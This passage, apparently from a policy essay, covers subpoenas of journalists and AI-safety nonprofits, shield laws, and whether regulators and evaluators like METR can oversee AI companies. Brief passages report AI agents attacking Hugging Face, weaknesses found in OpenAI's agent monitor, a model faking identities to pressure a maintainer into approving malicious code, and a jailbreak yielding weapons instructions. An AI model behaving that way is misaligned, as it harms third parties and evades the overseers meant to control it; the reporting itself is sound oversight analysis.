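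| The reporter, in a search of her home or devices | Everything on the devices | Prosecutors only | Privacy Protection Act |

A phone log that shows a call between a safety researcher and a reporter on the night before a story may be enough for an investigator to identify the source, even though it doesn't record what they said. A reporter who receives a subpoena can challenge it in court, but the phone company that holds the log has less reason to do so, and a judge can forbid it to tell the reporter about the subpoena.

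### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

After Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its for-profit conversion, OpenAI countersued, accusing him of harassment. In 2025 it used the case to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised its plans. By October at least seven had said publicly that they had been subpoenaed, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025): the Midas Project, Encode, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. NBC News's story about the subpoenas set off the dispute over the Tarbell Center's funding.

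The Midas Project is a watchdog with one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. It had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's history, and had organised an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed. On 19 August a man came to Johnston's door in Oklahoma with legal papers. OpenAI demanded the date, amount and source of all the group's funding, and all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure.

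Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff, had worked on California's SB 53 and filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the subpoena's nine requests, and the blogger thezvi reproduced them in *OpenAI #15*. Six were about Musk's bid for OpenAI or the involvement of Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute. The other three covered all of Encode's funders, all its documents on OpenAI's governance, and all its documents on SB 53 or the bill's possible effect on OpenAI.

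A demand for every communication on a subject covers emails to reporters and conversations with former employees, even though the nine requests mention neither group. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) reported Johnston's view that the demand to his own group amounted to asking for a list of everyone with whom it had discussed the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees. Full compliance would indeed have given OpenAI the records of the confidential conversations with former employees that *The OpenAI Files* drew on.

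OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk had funded the groups. Kwon wrote that Encode had sided with Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind it. He gave a similar reason for the subpoenas to the other groups, some of which he called newly formed. He also said that requests for "all" documents are standard and that lawyers then negotiate them down. Johnston replied that the Midas Project was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money.

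Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the groups, acknowledges that OpenAI's counterclaim entitled it to relevant evidence from outsiders. But he argues that the requests had to be narrow, and that Encode's brief already disclosed funding information. Kwon's explanation fits the six requests about Musk and his possible allies, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's files on a state bill, or why asking directly about Musk's money would not have been enough. The technology journalist Timothy Lee plausibly suggested that OpenAI may have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them poorly, but the groups' confidential sources faced the same risk whether or not OpenAI intended it.

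No judge is known to have ordered any of the groups to comply. In late August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and Meta's part in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Field reported that the court complained about how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". The ruling limited the subject OpenAI could pursue but did not decide whether its demands to the nonprofits were lawful. Encode sent a formal objection and refused to hand over its documents. Calvin says OpenAI never replied, and Kwon has since said that discovery is closed.

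Under the federal rules, a written objection suspends the duty to hand over documents until the other side gets a court order. A small group that knows the rule and finds a lawyer quickly can therefore refuse an excessive demand fairly cheaply. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Without such help, a frightened volunteer might send everything.

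The Midas Project kept most of its records, but when Johnston applied for legal insurance after the subpoena, every insurer refused, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston blamed news coverage of the case, so his decision to speak publicly may have contributed. Insurance paid most of Mother Jones's $3 million defence against Frank VanderSloot. The Midas Project would have to pay to defend a similar claim from a budget that was under $75,000 in the year before the subpoena.

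Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" and that he might be risking his career by posting this.

### The New York Times reporters' notes

OpenAI also asked for reporters' notes and other files behind New York Times articles in the copyright suit the newspaper brought against it. Copyright protects only original work, and OpenAI wanted the files to test whether the articles were original. One of the newspaper's lawyers told the court that the case concerned more than 10 million works, according to Courthouse News.

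In September 2024, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make the New York Times give OpenAI its reporters' notes, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Force NYT to Hand Over Reporters’ Notes, Judge Says* (2024). A year later she also refused to give OpenAI and Microsoft the user logs of an AI tool used by the newspaper's staff. She found that the logs were irrelevant and the demand was disproportionate to the needs of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times’ AI Tool Logs* (2025).

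OpenAI's request covered so many articles that it could have exposed people who had spoken to the newspaper about other subjects, though nothing in the dispute suggests that the company was trying to identify a particular source. A publisher that sues an AI company over copyright opens its own files to discovery, and one with confidential sources has to consider that risk.

### Shield laws and the Apple case

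About 40 states and the District of Columbia have shield laws, and courts in most other states recognise some protection for reporters. New York's statute protects confidential sources absolutely. California's constitution has, since 1980, barred courts from holding a reporter in contempt for refusing to name a source or hand over unpublished material. A litigant in California who wants a journalist's records from a phone company or other third party must normally tell the journalist at least five days in advance.

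California's law protects reporters less when they are the ones being sued. It prevents punishment for contempt but not every other penalty, so a judge in a defamation case may sometimes order a reporter to name her source, or stop her from relying on a source she will not name. The judge first has to weigh how important the information is and whether the claimant could get it elsewhere.

The best precedent for a technology leak is *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006). In November 2004 two websites, PowerPage and AppleInsider, described an unreleased Apple device for connecting musical instruments to a computer. Apple sued the unknown leakers for theft of trade secrets. It got permission to subpoena the sites and PowerPage's email provider, and a trial judge refused to block the subpoena for the emails.

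A California appeals court reversed that decision for three reasons. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law, bars email providers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, even under subpoena. The state's shield law, which covers newspapers, magazines and "other periodical" publications, also protected news websites. And the First Amendment required Apple to try harder to find the leaker by other means. Apple had questioned about 30 employees who had access to the leaked file, but not under oath. A court later ordered Apple to pay about $700,000 of the publishers' legal fees.

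The rule that a company must look elsewhere before turning to the reporter protects the reporter better than the source. Suppose only eight employees knew that the AI company in the earlier example had skipped a safety test, and the company sues whoever revealed it. To satisfy the court, its lawyers would question all eight under oath. The researcher would then have to admit that she had called the reporter, commit perjury or refuse to answer, and the reporter would not have to testify.

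### Federal courts and the PRESS Act

The United States has no federal shield law. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that reporters have no First Amendment right to refuse to testify before a grand jury. Justice Lewis Powell, who supplied the fifth vote, wrote that judges should still balance press freedom against the need for testimony case by case. Most federal appeals courts have relied on his opinion to recognize a qualified privilege, mainly in civil cases. The person demanding a source's name generally has to show that the name is important to the case and can't be obtained another way.

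A company can to some extent choose which of these rules applies, because federal courts apply state privilege law to state claims and federal privilege law to federal claims. If the AI company sued the leaker under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the reporter would probably have to rely on the weaker federal privilege, even in San Francisco.

Catherine Herridge's case shows how a reporter can lose under the federal rule. In 2017 Herridge, then at Fox News, reported on an FBI investigation of the scientist Yanping Chen, whom prosecutors never charged. Chen sued the government over the leak and needed the source's name to prove who was responsible. When Herridge refused to give it, a federal judge held her in contempt in 2024 and fined her $800 a day. He suspended the fine while she appealed, and an appeals court upheld his ruling in September 2025. Chen may well have been wronged, and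 she had little hope of a remedy without the name.

The PRESS Act would have stopped federal authorities from forcing journalists to identify sources, except in narrow cases such as preventing terrorism or imminent violence. It would also have limited what they could demand from phone and email companies. The House of Representatives passed it without opposition in January 2024. That November, Donald Trump told Republicans to kill the bill, and in December Senator Tom Cotton blocked it, arguing that it would protect people who leak national secrets. The bill expired in January 2025, and Congress has not enacted a replacement.

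### Does a watchdog or newsletter writer count as a journalist?

A newsletter writer who publishes regularly has a good claim to California's protection, because the *O'Grady* court refused to rank news sites by how professional they were. The Midas Project's claim is less certain, because *The OpenAI Files* was a single long report and a judge might not call it a "periodical" publication.

The federal privilege depends more on purpose. In *Shoen v. Shoen* (1993), the Ninth Circuit extended it to the author of a book about the family behind the moving company U-Haul, because he had gathered his information to publish it. Under that test, the Midas Project's interviews for *The OpenAI Files* would probably qualify. Encode's messages to legislators about SB 53 would not, because Encode was lobbying rather than gathering material for a story.

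The First Amendment right of association can let an advocacy group keep its supporters' identities and its internal strategy from an opponent in court. But in a 2010 case about California's ban on same-sex marriage, the Ninth Circuit limited this protection for campaign messages to those exchanged among a group's core members. An email from Encode to a reporter or a former OpenAI employee would probably not be protected.

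Someone who posts allegations on a forum may have no legal right to keep their sources secret. New Jersey's highest court ruled in 2011 that a woman who had posted about a software company on a message board could not use the state's shield law, although she said she was investigating the industry. Much early information about AI companies appears in forum posts and on social media, so some of the people who publish it may have to name their sources. A former employee who fears being identified through a subpoena is therefore safer speaking to an established newsletter than to a campaigner.

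### Protection in Europe and Canada

The European Media Freedom Act has applied since August 2025. Under Article 4, member states may not force media outlets or their editorial staff to reveal sources, and may not search them or put spyware on their devices to find those sources. Exceptions require an overriding public interest and approval from a judge or other independent authority, which in urgent cases can come afterwards. Unlike the EU's anti-SLAPP directive, the act is a regulation, so reporters can rely on it directly. It covers people and organisations whose professional activity is providing news or other media under their own editorial control. That should include a full-time newsletter writer but probably not a campaign group that occasionally publishes reports.

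In Britain, a court can order a publisher to reveal a source only if disclosure is necessary for justice, national security or the prevention of disorder or crime. William Goodwin, a trainee on The Engineer magazine, learned in 1989 that a software company was in financial trouble. The company persuaded the English courts that it needed the name of his source, and he paid a £5,000 fine for refusing to give it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1996 that the order and fine had violated his freedom of expression, partly because the company already had an injunction against publication.

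Canada's Journalistic Sources Protection Act of 2017 requires anyone who wants a source's name to prove that there is no other reasonable way to get it and that the public interest favours disclosure. It protects people whose main occupation is journalism, so an engineer who writes an AI newsletter at weekends would not qualify.

### The Justice Department and reporters' sources

Under President Joe Biden, the Justice Department largely stopped using subpoenas and warrants to find reporters' sources. Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew that policy in April 2025. Under the replacement rules, prosecutors can again demand reporters' records and testimony, though they are supposed to try to get the information in other ways first, get senior approval and normally give the reporter advance notice. A reporter cannot sue the department for breaking these rules.

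Prosecutors soon used their new freedom when they ordered AT&T in November 2025 to hand over the call records of Matthew Cole, a freelance reporter for The New York Times, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation*.

On 14 January 2026 FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone, laptops and watch. They were investigating a government contractor whom prosecutors accused of keeping classified documents. Natanson had written a few weeks before the search that more than 1,000 federal employees had contacted her, so the devices could have exposed many people with no connection to the case. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How subpoenas against journalists threaten press freedom* (2026) lists the search among measures that it says create a climate of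 fear.

The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 generally forbids searches for journalists' unpublished material, with exceptions, including some for reporters suspected of offences involving national defence information. In February the magistrate judge who had approved the warrant criticised prosecutors for not mentioning the act in their application. He refused to let them search the devices and said he would review the contents himself.

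In March 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed The Wall Street Journal over a 23 February article about Pentagon worries that a military operation in Iran could be long. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, defended the subpoena, saying that any witness to illegal leaks, "whether a reporter or otherwise", should expect one, according to beSpacific's *Justice Department subpoenas Wall Street Journal over media leaks* (2026).

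The Justice Department went further in July, after The New York Times reported that Trump had switched planes on a trip because of security concerns about the Air Force One jet that Qatar donated. The Times published a second article on 9 July, and the next evening agents went to reporters' homes with subpoenas to testify before a grand jury the following Wednesday, according to NPR's *Justice Department subpoenas New York Times reporters over Air Force One reporting* (2026).

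Prosecutors also subpoenaed phone companies for call and text records connected with five Times journalists. At least three of the numbers belonged to the journalists' relatives, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporters’ phone records sought in secret DOJ subpoenas* (2026). A subpoena to Google came with a court order forbidding the company to reveal it. *Officials sought phone records of NYT journalists and their relatives* (Tucker and Noveck, 2026) reports that two subpoenas covered records from 1 January, six months before the articles. The newspaper's lawyers took this as a sign that prosecutors wanted to learn about the reporters' sources generally. The newspaper also said it had received no advance notice. Jay Clayton, the federal prosecutor in charge, had told senators that his office followed its protocols.

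On 23 July the department withdrew the subpoenas after Judge Arun Subramanian rebuked it in court. "Subpoenas are the last step," he said. "Not the first step, but the last step." The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker notes that prosecutors could still reissue them after further investigation. The newspaper won because it learned of the subpoenas and had lawyers who could be in court within a week. A freelance reporter whose phone company received a secret order might not learn of it or have lawyers who could act that quickly.

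### Why AI reporting is more exposed now

AI companies are taking on more national security work, which makes federal prosecutors more likely to investigate leaks about them. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Government specialists also test whether models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Some of the results are classified, and prosecutors can use the Espionage Act to charge a person who leaks defence secrets.

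The government has good reason to keep some of this information secret. A report on how a model failed a weapons test could include the instructions the model gave. But secrecy can also hide a rushed test or a broken promise, and a source may not know which details are classified.

Leaks of ordinary company secrets are harder to prosecute. Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime, so a company can ask the FBI to investigate a leak, but prosecutors have to prove that the leaker intended someone other than the owner to profit from the secret. That is hard to prove against a researcher who told a reporter about a skipped safety test.

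If someone leaked a test of a chatbot model to a reporter, the company would probably have to sue the unknown leaker itself, and a reporter in California could refuse to name her source. If the company had built the same model for the Pentagon and the test was classified, a federal grand jury could demand the name. California's shield law would not apply, and the reporter might have to choose between naming her source and going to jail.

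## Could regulators, auditors and outside evaluators replace the press?

Regulators, auditors and outside evaluators can examine things that no reporter can, such as an unreleased model or a company's confidential test results. They cannot yet replace the press, because the company usually decides what they see, or starts the process by reporting on itself.

### The case for confidential oversight

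Some facts about frontier models are dangerous to publish, such as the instructions a model gave in a weapons test. If a company has a weakness in its defences against theft, an article describing the weakness helps thieves until the company fixes it. A confidential report to a regulator can get either problem fixed without making the dangerous details public.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its worry about speeding up other developers is convenient for a company with competitors, but a published training method is available to every developer, including careless ones.

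Employees deserve some privacy too. Internal messages about a failed test identify the engineers who ran it, and an investigator can read them without making a junior engineer's mistake public.

Evaluators can also sometimes test a model before its release, which reporters cannot do. In September 2026, for example, METR published a summary of the tests it ran on Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released the model.

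Finally, a leak can make a company share less with its own safety staff and with evaluators. METR lost its technical contact at OpenAI because of a leak investigation that ended with the company firing three safety researchers. But OpenAI chose that response, so the episode counts against harsh leak investigations as much as against leaks. Evaluators can also lose secrets. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

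### What the official channels cover

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out identifying details.

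Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

The definition of an incident is narrow. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, had done so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk by doing so. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the breach did or did not meet this definition, and outsiders could not use the state's files to check.

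**New York**'s RAISE Act will require large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, starting in January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish an annual report. New York's deadline is shorter than California's, but both start only when the company notices an incident. OpenAI, for example, did not link its agents to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July 2026, nine days after it began. Counting from that date, New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's on 4 August. Poor monitoring therefore delays the report, and a company that never notices an incident won't report it at all.

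Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Unlike an incident report, an audit does not depend on something going visibly wrong. An auditor who compared a company's safety framework with its test records could find a skipped test. The first audits are more than a year away, so nobody knows how thorough they will be or how much readers will learn from them.

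**The European Union**'s AI Act puts extra duties on the largest models, and presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The AI Office can also demand documents and test a model itself, a power that SB 53 does not give California. The Office must protect trade secrets, so the public sees little of what it receives.

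Voluntary access fills some of the gaps. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let evaluators examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. xAI was not among them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before release, according to a written answer from the Foreign Office (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026). The Foreign Office credits the institute's "strong relationships" with developers, which a company can end more easily than it can escape a legal duty. After the Hugging Face breach, Chi Onwurah, the chair of a parliamentary committee, wrote to ask the government what incident-reporting rules applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

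| Channel | What the company provides | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Published frameworks; anonymous annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | State office | Published frameworks; annual report |
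| Illinois, SB 315, audits from 2028 | Evidence for a yearly audit | Independent auditor | No audits yet |
| EU AI Act | Test results and serious incidents | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | A list of the models covered, and whatever summaries companies publish |
| Voluntary evaluation | Whatever the company agrees to show | METR, the AI Security Institute and others | Evaluators' reports, minus any redactions |

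### METR inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of what a trusted outsider can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR got more access than METR had expected, even though Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

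METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Readers can check only part of the reasoning. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, but other reasonable ways of analysing them give figures from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR's confidence in the "about twice" figure therefore rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR could list the types of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe the evidence itself.

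METR could still say several things that embarrassed the company. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible, Brinsa reports. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reporter would have needed a leak to find this, but METR could publish it because Anthropic did not use its right to redact it.

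METR (2026) had already written in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of staff offered little evidence about the level of risk.

But METR depends on the company for access, much as a technology reporter depends on it for interviews. Bot Mutiny notes METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed the change but could not determine the split.

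Members of the British Parliament have tried to see the material METR saw. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused on its behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied that day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a committee.

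Byrne is right that the two are different, and Anthropic had already trusted an outside nonprofit with the evidence. But the company can reasonably doubt that a committee would keep it secret. In 2018 another Commons committee made a visiting American businessman hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and then published them. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality would be a better recipient than a committee or a newspaper, but no such regulator oversees frontier AI in Britain.

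### The review of OpenAI's breach

OpenAI limited outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach in a different way. It asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July, Forlini reported, though noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the formal scope as 26 June to 13 July, with most of the work on the final week. According to the opening statement of the reviewers' report, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. The reviewers took no payment.

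The limits on the review excluded the earlier training incidents, the company's own investigation, a compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's plans to fix the problem. There was a practical case for these limits, because the analysts had only six days and a wider review would have taken longer to publish.

Despite the narrow scope, the analysts corrected OpenAI's first account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. No reporter could have made that correction without the transcripts.

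But the review could not cover the warnings OpenAI missed or how long the company took to realise that its agents were responsible. Readers learned of those from Reuters, The New York Times and OpenAI's own report.

A narrow scope can mislead readers more easily than a redaction, because a redaction shows that something is missing. METR rightly listed what it had not examined, but many people who hear that independent experts reviewed an incident will assume that they reviewed all of it.

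### How newsrooms withhold dangerous details

Reporters can describe a failure without publishing instructions for repeating it. In July 2015 Wired reported that two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had taken control of a Jeep over the internet while a reporter was driving it on a highway. The researchers had told the manufacturer months earlier, and withheld a crucial part of the code when they published their work. Three days after the story appeared, the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

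In October 2025, NBC News reported that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, had made several OpenAI models give instructions for making weapons. It did not publish the prompt, which still worked on some of the models.

The same method would suit most stories about internal tests. Readers need to know that a model gave dangerous help, who at the company knew and what they did next, but they don't need the model's answer. When a reporter requests comment, she can ask the company which details would cause harm, then take its objections to an independent expert.

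She should not simply accept the company's view, because a company can easily describe embarrassing facts as dangerous. In 2004 the White House persuaded The New York Times to hold a story about government eavesdropping without warrants, arguing that publishing it would help terrorists. The newspaper published the story more than a year later, after leaving out some technical details. It could have left those details out the first time, and readers would have learned of the programme before or soon after the 2004 election.

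### Which failures each channel can catch

Evaluators are best at finding what a model can do. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood, in a three-week search, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. In a test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Journalists could not have learned of this behaviour from a leak before the institute ran the test.

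Incident reports work for events that a company notices and recognises as serious, and audits can find broken procedures that leave a paper trail. Neither works well for decisions that people kept out of writing, such as a manager telling a team to hurry or an executive dismissing a warning. Someone who was present has to describe those, and a witness who doubts that officials will act may prefer to tell a reporter.

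Reporters can also show that a company is evading an official channel. Facebook's 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, required an independent review of its privacy practices every two years. The accounting firm PwC reviewed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and found that the company's privacy controls were working. During that period, Facebook learned from a story in the Guardian that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

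In March 2018 Carole Cadwalladr, the reporter whom Arron Banks later sued, revealed the scale of Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data in the Observer, and The New York Times published its own investigation. Their main source was Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee. Facebook's lawyers threatened the Observer the day before publication. The Federal Trade Commission then investigated, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

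PwC had access that Cadwalladr lacked, but reviews of this kind rely heavily on the company's own account of its controls. Illinois's auditors could face the same problem if a company's records list a test that its staff never ran properly. California's SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, so the state can learn from a newspaper reader about an incident that the developer did not report.
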